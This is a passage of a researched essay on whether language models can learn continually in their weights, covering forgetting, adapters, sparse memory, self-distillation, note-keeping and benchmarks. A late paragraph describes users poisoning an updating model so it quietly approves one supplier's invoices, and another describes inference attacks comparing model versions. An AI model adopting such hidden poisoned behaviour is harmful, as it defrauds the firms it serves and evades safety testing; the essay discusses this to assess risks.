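METR tentatively found that nothing, including limits on compute for training or experiments, would block further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But that could be true of a company that isn't close to a runaway. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could speed up progress only to a certain ceiling. Progress would continue after that, but adding more agents would no longer make it faster.

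METR also reported seeing no strong diminishing returns, which is more relevant here. In the passages thezvi quotes, METR concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but said it might be missing important bottlenecks.

METR's public findings include no estimate of r or of the elasticity of substitution at Anthropic. It would also be hard to tell from a year of records what would happen if AI labour grew much faster than experiment compute. Anthropic might be the first to find out, if it keeps adding agents and more of their experiments end up waiting for chips.

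## Whether a model can keep learning without forgetting

A released model's weights don't change, so a research discovery may have to be held for the next training run, which can be months away. If a model could update its weights while in use, some improvements would arrive sooner, and an assistant told on Monday to file documents by client would still do so on Tuesday. Changing the weights is easy, but it is hard to do so without damaging the model's existing abilities.

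### Why new training damages old abilities

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, both equal to 1. It answers question A by adding them, and the right answer is 2. It answers question B with the first weight alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on B raises the first weight to 3, which fixes B but changes the answer to A from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both questions, but training only on B leaves the second weight at 1 because that weight has no effect on B.

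Language models forget for the same reasons. Each weight serves many skills, and the algorithm computes an update only from the new data. *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (Chaudhry, 2026) argues that a model with one fixed set of weights inevitably loses old knowledge when it learns something new. The two-weight model suggests that "inevitably" is too strong, since weights that suit both tasks can exist, although training only on the new data does not favor them.

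Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported this forgetting in 1989, in small networks that learned one task after another. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, traces the problem to that period. According to Transformer, large language models still have the problem, while people forget more gradually. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Some newer AI designs copy this division.

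### Storing a fact, using it and choosing it

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small open model with four billion weights on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked the model questions that weren't in the training text, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

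A model trained repeatedly on the same sentence could often recite the fact in it but not use it. It might repeat that Zorvathine melts in the cold without concluding that a vessel made of Zorvathine would melt. Its scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher when the grading accepted any answer that stated the fact than when it required the right conclusion. Training on 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, cut the gap to three or four points. The gap appeared as soon as the model had learned a fact, so it reflects poor learning rather than forgetting.

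Forgetting appeared later in training. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

How long the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later facts, and little on how it was taught the fact itself. In a separate test, using varied examples to teach ten later facts raised accuracy on the earlier one by about 38 points, while using them to teach the earlier fact had no clear effect. Teaching a fact well once is therefore not enough to keep the model from forgetting it.

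Some of the forgotten material was still in the weights. In 54 cases the model failed every question about a fact, but the original sentence typically kept 69% of the extra probability it had gained in training. Most of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model was trained on later. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model lost access to the old facts but didn't erase them, though they didn't show that the old answers could be recovered.

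Training on varied examples also made the model worse at unrelated questions. After it was trained on 20 facts, its score on 100 such questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81% to 62%. Ordinary news might do less harm, since most of these facts contradicted what the model already knew.

In all these tests, researchers chose what the model should learn and supplied the right answers. An assistant at work would have to decide for itself what to learn. "File by client" is a lasting rule for one firm, while "leave this one out" probably applies to a single invoice. A model that never forgot anything could still mistake the second instruction for a lasting rule.

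*HERD* (2026), which trains improvements to an agent's instructions into its weights, relies on verified answers and on information about when one task ends and the next begins, neither of which users provide. Its suggested substitutes include users' corrections and the majority answer from several attempts. But the majority answer can be wrong, as when an assistant files by date on every attempt and the user wants a different order.

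### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The most direct remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes old material with the new. Training the tiny model on A and B together could produce weights of 3 and −1.

Replay works, but the amount of material to replay keeps growing, as Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. If a model replayed every earlier lesson once each time it learned a new one, 1,000 lessons would require about 500,000 replays. Replaying only a sample takes less computation but may miss an ability that nobody thought to include. Developers also train models in several rounds and have to preserve the results of each.

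Another approach, elastic weight consolidation, discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In simplified form, training minimises

error on the new task + λ × sum of [importance of each weight × (its change)²]

where λ sets how strongly the method protects old abilities. No old data is needed during the new training, but the protection can get in the way of learning. In the tiny model, a penalty strong enough to keep the first weight at 1 would preserve the answer to A and make B impossible to learn.

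### Small added adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter for it consists of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original grid. Together, the two thin grids contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original.

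A model's behaviour can still change when its original weights are frozen, because the adapter affects its answers whenever it is switched on. O'Neill and colleagues used adapters in their main experiment and still saw severe forgetting. They also tried to make each new adapter overlap less with the earlier ones. The overlap fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with this change and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to be a clear improvement.

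A developer could instead keep a separate adapter for each task and load only the relevant one. Removing the adapter would restore the original model exactly. But the number of adapters grows with every task, as Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Meta-UCF*, and the system has to choose the right one. Some questions also need several adapters at once. For example, an assistant might need one document for a client's payment terms and another for the client's discount. *Latent Merger* (2026) addresses such questions by combining the adapters for a set of documents into one adapter of limited size.

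Newer systems can produce an adapter without a separate training run by using a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another network. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes several such systems that read a document and generate an adapter for it in one pass. *vSFT* (2026) does something similar with a supervisor's comments on an agent's work, which comes close to turning a correction into a change in the weights. However, the lasting record can be ordinary text, with the system generating the adapter only when it needs it.

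*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) goes further and produces all the weights of a small network from three examples. It is a proof of concept on puzzles made of short strings of digits, so it provides little evidence about whether the method could capture a year of office work.

*Microfitting* (2026) applies adapters to a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A hypernetwork generates an initial adapter, which is then trained briefly on questions about a document. Each adapter has 12.7 million weights and works with standard software for serving LoRA models. This makes it practical to save what a model learns from a document, but separate adapters don't show that one model can absorb everything in them.

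### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues looked for a way to store new facts without changing most of the model. They replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory of one million slots. The model looks up only a small number of slots for each token, so training can change those slots and leave the rest alone.

Updating every slot a fact used still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot by how specific it was to the new material:

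score = share of the new batch's lookups × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 general batches, a slot that receives 4% of the new lookups but is used in 900 general batches scores about 0.004. A slot that receives only 1% of the new lookups but is used in four general batches scores about 0.053. The method trains slots like the second and protects those like the first.

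The model then learned 1,000 facts in sequence. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general knowledge, fell by 11% with the sparse method, 71% with LoRA, and 89% when ordinary training could change all the weights. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

This is one of the better results because the sequence was long and the differences were large. But the model was small, and the lessons were facts with short answers. A broad skill might need changes in many more places than a fact does. Lin and colleagues had also built the memory into the model before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to existing models and again found little forgetting, although the balance between learning and retention depended on the task.

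### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a three-billion-weight language model, and on a robot task with a seven-billion-weight model. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old abilities.

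Shenfeld and colleagues studied the reason with a much smaller network, which first learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even number as the answer for an even digit and any odd number for an odd one. Afterwards, they measured how well it still recognised clothing.

Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns a total probability of 80% to even answers, including 1% to "0". Reinforcement learning can reach full accuracy by making each even answer somewhat more likely. Fine-tuning might use "0" as the label for every even digit, which forces the network to move probability away from the answers it had rated most likely. Both methods solve the task, but fine-tuning on these labels requires a much bigger change.

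Researchers measure the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same answers. One form of it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. If the total probability of even answers rises from 80% to 100%, with each even answer becoming a quarter more likely, the divergence is about 0.22. If the new model always answers "0", the divergence is about 4.6.

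KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that required the smallest possible change to the model, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from staying close to the original model rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

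The relationship between divergence and forgetting may be weaker in other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning, but it reported a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation, and called the link "still not fully understood".

Reinforcement learning also needs a score, which everyday work often lacks. *Self-distillation* gets around this by using one model as both teacher and student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe the steps:

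1. The teacher sees a task together with an example of a good answer.
2. The student sees only the task and writes its own answer.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its choice of each word moves closer to the teacher's.

The method trains a model to do without an example what it can already do with one in its context window. In a test of choosing software tools, a model with seven billion weights solved 42% of tasks without an example and all of them with a suitable one. The model with the example, which serves as the teacher, diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples. In a separate experiment, one model learned three skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

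O'Neill and colleagues got less encouraging results with facts. After 20 updates, models trained with this kind of self-distillation correctly answered 27–31% of questions about earlier facts, while models given ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples answered 46%. The experiments used different models and material, so their results don't contradict each other. But success with three skills is weak evidence that the method would still work after hundreds of small corrections.

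A demonstration isn't always available either. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) mentions a variant in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages. This variant suits a coding agent, which gets many error messages, better than an assistant whose mistakes a client may not notice for months.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it works, but usually only for the task at hand. *Continual-ARC* (2026) notes that the strongest systems on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, adapt to the puzzles this way and then discard the changes. The systems never receive a new example of a puzzle type they have already adapted to, so their scores don't show whether the learning would last.

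Titans, a design from Google Research, gives a model a small memory network whose weights change as the model reads. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that this network learns to associate pieces of information with one another, and changes its weights more when new information doesn't fit its predictions. Older associations gradually fade, and the main model's weights stay fixed.

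After fine-tuning, the largest Titans model, which had 760 million weights, answered more than 90% of questions correctly in a test that scattered facts across texts of a million tokens. That result is impressive for such a small model, but the test mainly measures how well a model handles a very long text, whereas an assistant has to retain a correction through months of unrelated work.

Nested Learning, from the same researchers, extends the idea to several update speeds. In its Hope design, some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. The fast blocks can pick up new information while the slow ones keep older knowledge, and some of what the fast blocks learn can pass to the slow ones over time.

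One experiment taught models two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in the context window. An ordinary model lost much of its Manchu after it was taught Kalamang, while a version that updates at three speeds kept nearly all of it. For some tests, the researchers replaced parts of an existing Llama model with eight billion weights and trained it on another 15 billion tokens, so companies might be able to adapt current models without training new ones from scratch.

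Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning is not a breakthrough and probably only makes models "forget a little bit less". He added that people still prepare the data. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that his results were enough. Both were talking about early versions, but the point about prepared data also applies to most later work.

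### Models that write their own lessons

Varied examples work better than repetition, and a model could write them itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* describes a system called SEAL that rewrites new information as training data and can also choose settings for the update, such as how strongly to adjust the weights. Reinforcement learning trains it to write more useful examples. Better examples could help with both learning and retention, but the update still comes from new material, so SEAL doesn't remove the basic cause of forgetting.

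*PAPER2LLM++* (2026) uses research papers to update a model automatically. When a model learned from each of 30 papers separately, it improved on new test questions for 24 of them. Most of the failures involved retrieval, planning, interaction or checking results. Automated researchers would need those skills, and reading about a better method evidently isn't always enough to acquire them.

Learning from its own successes may also make a model more consistent without making it more inventive. In *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It* (2026), a model wrote methods for packing items into bins and trained on the ones that worked best. Over five cycles the average method improved, and three repeat runs gave similar results. The best method, however, only matched a well-known one. This was only five cycles with one model, so it doesn't establish a general limit.

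Georgia Tech's Synapse, from September 2026, uses a separate teacher model to write the lessons for a student model. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented elections, sporting events and disasters for 2030 to 2035, so that no model could have seen them in training. The teacher writes news articles of about 1,000 words from these invented facts, and the student trains on them. The student then trains on pairs of answers, learning to prefer a correct explanation to an outdated or invented one, and to decline to answer when it lacks the information.

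Zheng and colleagues inserted 542 facts into three models. Accuracy was 14.23 points higher than with earlier methods, although the gain varied widely. According to Inc. Russia, accuracy was 74% for Llama 3.1, compared with 63% for one of the best alternatives, and 79% for Gemma 3, compared with 54%.

Synapse helped most with questions that required connecting several events or working out their effects. It was less reliable on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented typhoon, where looking up the number worked better. Combining Synapse with ten retrieved facts gave the best results overall. An assistant built this way might be able to explain why a client's late payments matter but still need to look up the amount.

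The comparison with retrieval partly reflects how the models respond to questions about unfamiliar events. Llama 3.1 averaged only 17% with existing retrieval methods because it often declined to answer even when it had the relevant facts. Training a model to rely on the retrieved text might narrow that gap without storing the facts in its weights.

Zheng and colleagues also explain why invented facts can make weight updates look worse than they are. If a model is trained on the claim that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, the claim conflicts with what the model learned earlier about Britain and European football. When they tested such contradictions, a model correctly answered only 18% of questions about related facts. Synapse mostly avoids this problem by using future events, but its developers haven't tested it on a continuing stream of real news.

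### Whether usable methods only await scaling

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that the necessary techniques may already exist. An overhang here means unused progress that could produce a sudden jump once companies apply it at scale. Models already learn quickly from their context and store a lot of knowledge in their weights. The essay argues that if methods like Titans and Hope can connect the two in large models, AGI may be closer than many people expect.

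The published tests are much smaller than the job they would have to do:

| Method | Model size in the main tests | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 3 billion weights for language, 7 billion for robotics | One new task at a time |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion in the tool-use test | Three skills in sequence |
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts in sequence |
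| Titans | Up to 760 million | Information in long texts |
| Nested Learning | Up to 8 billion | New categories and two languages in sequence |
| Synapse | 8 billion for Llama 3.1 | 542 facts about invented events |

None of these experiments combines a leading model with months of varied work, a long series of updates and a broad check for lost abilities. *Microfitting* uses a larger model but gives each document its own adapter.

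It isn't clear that scale alone would reduce forgetting. A larger model has more room for new knowledge but also more abilities to lose. *RL's Razor* cites research in which larger models and more pretraining data reduced forgetting, while Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than the method of updating, as a reader of the *Overhang* essay argues. Synapse needs a teacher model to turn facts into lessons, and self-distillation needs good examples. Reinforcement learning needs reliable rewards, but users sometimes approve a bad answer or correct a good one.

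The claim is most convincing for updates that developers prepare in advance. They could teach a model recent news or a company's documents, test it and release it to everyone concerned. The evidence is much weaker for an assistant that learns from each day's work. *Continual-ARC* points out that researchers haven't yet used recurring tasks, which make up much of an office assistant's work, to compare learning in the weights with stored notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually test each kind of method differently, so fair comparisons between changes to prompts and changes to weights are rare.

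No leading developer has publicly reported deploying a large language model whose weights learn separately from each user. The 2026 essay *Overhang* says no frontier model had any form of weight-based learning in use. The nearest examples are more limited. According to *Hybrid Memory → Weight Pipeline*, a set of personal notes, Google's Gboard keyboard trains small models on people's phones and combines the updates. The coding company Cursor uses session records to train the model that searches for relevant code, not the language model that writes it.

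### What it would take to serve a changing model

A company would first have to be able to afford continual learning. Patel points out that a large model is cheap to serve when many users share its weights. Adapters keep most of the weights shared. An adapter of the size used in *Microfitting* takes about 25 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so adapters for 1,000 firms would fit in 25 gigabytes. Separate copies of even an eight-billion-weight model for those firms would take 16,000 gigabytes.

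Titans would need a separate memory network for each user, plus extra computation to update it. Hope would be harder to serve because almost all its weights can change. The *Overhang* essay predicts that early uses will involve either updates shared by many people or private versions for large companies that can pay for them. If an assistant did the work of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, a private set of weights could be worth the expense.

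Updating a model's weights can also reveal private information. *Timing is Everything* (2026) studies attacks that compare successive versions of a model. An attacker with a copy of an invoice could check how well the March and April versions predict its text. If April's version is much better, the invoice probably entered the training data that month. If a later version is much worse, the firm may have removed the invoice, so even deleting a record may leave a trace. From these changes, the attacker could guess when a client arrived or left.

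Malicious users could do more damage if the model learned from them directly. Transformer warns that a model that updated after every piece of feedback would be easy to push towards racism. *HERD* proposes testing changes and undoing those that fail, but the tests could miss harmful changes they weren't designed to cover. For example, someone might teach the assistant to approve every invoice from one supplier without affecting its scores on ordinary invoices. Separate adapters would at least confine the problem to one firm, although the firms would then lose the benefit of learning from one another.

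Safety testing is harder still, because current tests assume the model stays the same. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification, not the computation required. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one set of weights. If 1,000 firms each updated their assistant every week, they would produce 52,000 versions a year, far too many to examine by hand.

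*In-Cell Learning* tries to avoid this by allowing only changes that leave the released file the same. That may help a company keep track of which model it approved, but it can't guarantee that the old test results still apply, because the update is meant to change how the model behaves. O'Neill and colleagues' model got worse at unrelated mathematics and general knowledge after learning 20 harmless facts. What a model learns about refusing dangerous requests is stored in its weights too, so a developer would have to check after each update that the model still refuses them.

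## Whether notes, long contexts and retraining can replace learning in the weights

A company could avoid the problems of a constantly changing model by keeping its weights fixed between releases. If an assistant that files invoices by date is told on Monday to file them by client, it could follow the new rule on Tuesday by rereading Monday's conversation or looking up a note. The developer could also teach it the rule the next time it retrains the model. A system can clearly learn a single rule in these ways, but people disagree about whether the same methods could capture the judgement an employee builds up over months.

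### Keeping everything in the context window

The simplest method is to delete nothing, so that the model sees every past invoice and correction each time it gets a new request.

This takes much more computation as the text gets longer, because a standard language model compares each token with all the tokens before it. A text of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons. A text of 10 million tokens is 1,000 times as long but takes about 50 trillion comparisons, a million times as many. Developers have shortcuts that reduce this work. The model also stores intermediate results for every token, and Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers, notes that these can take up more memory than the model's own weights.

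Dario Amodei told Patel in February that lengthening contexts is an engineering problem rather than a research one. Developers have to train models on longer texts and fit the stored results onto their chips. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a one-million-token window would reach ten million in about eight months. But the largest windows seem to have grown much more slowly. Transformer reported in January that several companies offered one to two million tokens, which is no more than Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold.

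Models can also become less accurate as the context window fills. Patel said users notice this with very long contexts, and Amodei suggested that it happens when a developer trains a model on short texts and then has it work with long ones. If so, training on longer texts should help.

Finding a fact in a long text is also easier than learning from it. A person who read a manual a year ago may have forgotten the words but kept the skill. A model with the manual in its context window has the exact words but must work out the skill from them each time.

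### What a year of experience would cost

Suppose an employee reads, writes, hears and says 40,000 tokens (about 30,000 words) in a working day. Over 250 working days, that is 10 million tokens. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra launched at the same price as Claude Fable 5.1, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. For an assistant that handles 20 requests a day, the table compares the cost of rereading the whole year's record with the cost of rereading a 10,000-token summary. It assumes a context window large enough for the full record and leaves out the cost of the answers.

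| | Full record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per request | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Cost per request | $100 | $0.10 |
| Cost per year | $500,000 | $500 |
| Cost per year if rereading is 90% cheaper | $50,000 | $50 |

The last row includes the discount for caching, in which the provider stores the processed text and charges less to reuse it. Even with that discount, an agent that took 30 steps per request and reread the record at each step would cost $1.5 million a year.

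Making the summary would cost about $113 a year if the model read each day's 40,000 tokens once and wrote 1,000 tokens of notes. The assistant could also keep the full record on disk and fetch the 50,000 most relevant tokens for each request, for $2,500 a year. Constantly rereading the full record is therefore too expensive for most jobs, but the assistant can still afford to keep it, and the difficulty is knowing which parts matter.

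Text also leaves out much of what some employees learn from. If a video editor's assistant saved a screenshot every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens each, an eight-hour day would add 2.9 million tokens. Reading a year of these screenshots once would cost about $7,200.

### Notes and reusable skills

Many agents already keep notes. They can also save skills, which are instructions or programs that they reuse for similar tasks. Skills like the robot programs that Bai and colleagues froze and reused can store some things that are hard to put into words.

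Some of Patel's complaints have simple remedies of this kind. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests adding a code comment that explains the optimisation Claude Code undid, so that the model sees the reason for it before changing anything. He would also give a writing assistant Patel's earlier edits, so that it doesn't have to relearn his style each session. He points out that employers spend years training people, while hardly anyone has put as much work into an AI tool.

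Notes work when somebody knows what to write down. A clerk who can tell which of two similar clients an invoice belongs to may not know how she does it. Her past decisions could serve as examples, but the model would still have to find the pattern in them. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the essay's author doubts that a larger context would be enough, because more examples won't help if the model can't consider the right explanation.

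Notes also get worse as an agent rewrites them. If an agent condenses its notes every week and each rewrite loses or distorts 2% of the lessons, 36% will be intact after 50 weeks. Keeping the original notes prevents the loss, but the agent has to notice that its summary is wrong and go back to them.

A correct note can still make a model's answers worse when it is irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a test in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The essay predicts that newer models will use notes better, especially if developers train them to, and that this will give users much of the benefit of continual learning.

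### Retraining on past work

The developer could also train each new model on records of what earlier ones did. This changes the weights, but only between releases. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company trains its model further on recent work every week, and later every day.

The delay before a correction reaches users depends on how long training and testing take. If a company collects records for a month and then needs two months to train and test the model, the delay is two to three months. Daily updates would be much faster but would leave only a day to check whether the model has lost any abilities.

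Retraining one model on many users' records also tends to teach it what most users want, even where others want something different. Suppose 900 firms file documents by date and 100 file them by client. A model trained on all their records, without knowing which firm it is working for, does best by always filing by date, and the other 100 firms have to correct it every time. If the records include each firm's notes, training can teach the model to follow them. Retraining is therefore more useful for teaching a model how to use notes than for replacing them.

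A company could also retrain a model for one customer. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Ryan Greenblatt says that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that an AI could run the training itself. He thinks people learn at work in a similar way, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. Changing the weights could still make the model forget some of what it had learned before.

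### Tests of improvement with experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with fixed weights get better over a series of related tasks. In one of the six areas, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory searches, so remembering the formats helps. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

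Each system does the tasks once with its earlier experience and once from a fresh start on every question. The benchmark then calculates

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The table shows average gains across the six areas for several ways of storing experience.

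| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notes it writes itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts and searches memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
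| Notes it writes itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. It did beat written notes and ACE, but Mem0 matched it on gain. The 95% margins for GPT-5.4 with full history are also wide, at about nine points either way.

Agents often kept wrong early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong, and they gave too much weight to recent examples. When given the full history, GPT-5.4 improved within a stretch of similar tasks but gained almost nothing at the moment conditions changed, so it seems to have learned each situation separately.

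Even a perfect learner would start without experience and lose points on the early tasks, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that the best system learned only a quarter as much as a person would. The series were short, with tens of tasks each, and newer models may do better. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates weights, so the results don't show whether one would have done better than notes.

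*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on small machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition an agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, and in the other it started fresh each time.

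Experience helped the agents mainly early on. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the best solutions from agents with experience averaged 24 points higher on a 100-point scale than those from agents starting fresh. By the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience, but the other four agents finished within a point of their fresh-start scores. Most of the benefit came from reaching a working first solution sooner or starting with a better one. After that, the agents searched no better than they did without experience.

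In another experiment, each agent started every problem fresh but received cards summarising earlier findings. Some agents got cards from related problems and others from unrelated ones. Cards from related problems led to better first solutions for three of the four models, but then slowed them down. Very specific cards sometimes kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model.

These results come mostly from single runs, and half an hour may be too short for experience to matter much. The strongest models' final scores also improved the least, perhaps because they already did well from a fresh start. This fits Amodei's view that broad training can make up for some missing experience.

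### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn a game without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own context management. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

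OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why harnesses matter so much. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again every time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

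Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the extra 37 points did not come from a better-trained model. Extra reasoning can't explain them either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off, well above its best score in the standard harness. There should then be little private reasoning to keep, so the gain probably came mostly from how OpenAI's harness handled the history.

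Astra's results are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar setting. At its maximum reasoning setting in OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles.

The lower score in the standard harness also shows how much a model can lose when it has to rely on notes. That harness lets the model choose what to write down and carry forward. Astra's notes were unusually precise, but they still preserved too little for it to play as well as it could. Better engineering fixed the problem here, but only for games that people finish in about ten minutes.

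The benchmark measures learning within a game, so neither score shows whether Astra would play its fiftieth game better because of the first 49, or what it would retain months later. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, while a video editor has to learn what an audience likes from slow, unclear feedback. Patel, who proposed skill at new games as a measure of learning, still found in late November that GPT-6 couldn't replace his editor.

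### Whether better engineering is enough

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert argues that continual learning, as Dwarkesh Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He expects someone to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI rather than an improvement to language models. In the meantime, he expects larger models with better context to keep getting more useful.

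Amodei's best example is software. Patel points out that the necessary knowledge is already in the code, and Amodei takes this as support for his own case. A new engineer might need six months to understand the code, while the model reads it into its context. But Parth Asawa, who led the benchmark, says in an interview with Snorkel AI that coding agents explore the same codebase afresh in each session, whereas a person stops doing so after one or two tasks. This may not matter to a company that can afford the tokens.

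Amodei himself describes learning in context as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job. Patel's objection is strongest when months of experience change what a person notices, because a model can't write a note about something it overlooked.

Vladimir Nesov, an online commentator on AI timelines, argues that even true continual learning need not bring AGI sooner. In his view, pretraining gives models broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives them deep ability in the particular skills that developers choose to train. If continual learning only adapted a model to a job at the shallow level, it could be worth a lot of money and put many people out of work, but the model's deep skills would remain narrow. He thinks it would bring AGI sooner only if it let models train themselves to deep ability in whatever new skill they needed.

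One reply to Nesov is that learning on the job would let agents complete much longer tasks, which could speed up AI research even if the learning was shallow. He also made his argument when Claude Opus 4.5 was a leading model, and agents have since become much better at the engineering involved in training. If they can build practice tasks for new skills cheaply, the deep training no longer depends on people choosing each skill. But that would be automated reinforcement learning, which could happen even if no assistant remembered its earlier conversations with users.

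### Work that would separate the two views

The two sides could test their claims when an office replaces a worker. Suppose an experienced clerk leaves, and an equally able newcomer gets all her notes and past decisions. If the newcomer does the job as well as she did within a day, the written record contained nearly everything that mattered. If that takes six months, much of her skill was never in the record, or was too hard to learn by reading it.

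Bookkeeping under clear rules and much work on well-documented software would probably pass this test. Video editing, negotiation and managing people probably would not. In a talk at AI Engineer World's Fair 2026, a developer conference, a speaker named Su described expertise as knowing where to look and what to try, so that an expert doesn't have to search every possibility. A model could make up for some missing expertise by trying a hundred approaches in parallel, but only in work where attempts take few resources and somebody can tell which one succeeded.

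Notes, long contexts and retraining suit most AI research because researchers record their code and results, and agents can repeat most small experiments. Retraining also suits a single company's research better than the work of 1,000 firms with different filing rules, because the company owns all the records and wants every agent to learn the same lessons. Published papers tend to leave out failed ideas, but internal records can include them. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled also suggests that models can speed up research a great deal without learning in their weights as they work.

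It is doubtful whether these methods can teach research taste, especially a sense of which ideas will work in the largest models. Companies do few training runs of that size, so there are few examples to put in a context window or to train on. Researchers who have worked on several such runs may also have learned things they never wrote down. In Qin and colleagues' test, agents with experience made faster progress at first but rarely finished with better results, as one would expect if they had kept the methods without improving their judgement. A much better test would give agents problems that take weeks, with and without a year of a company's research records.

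## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work

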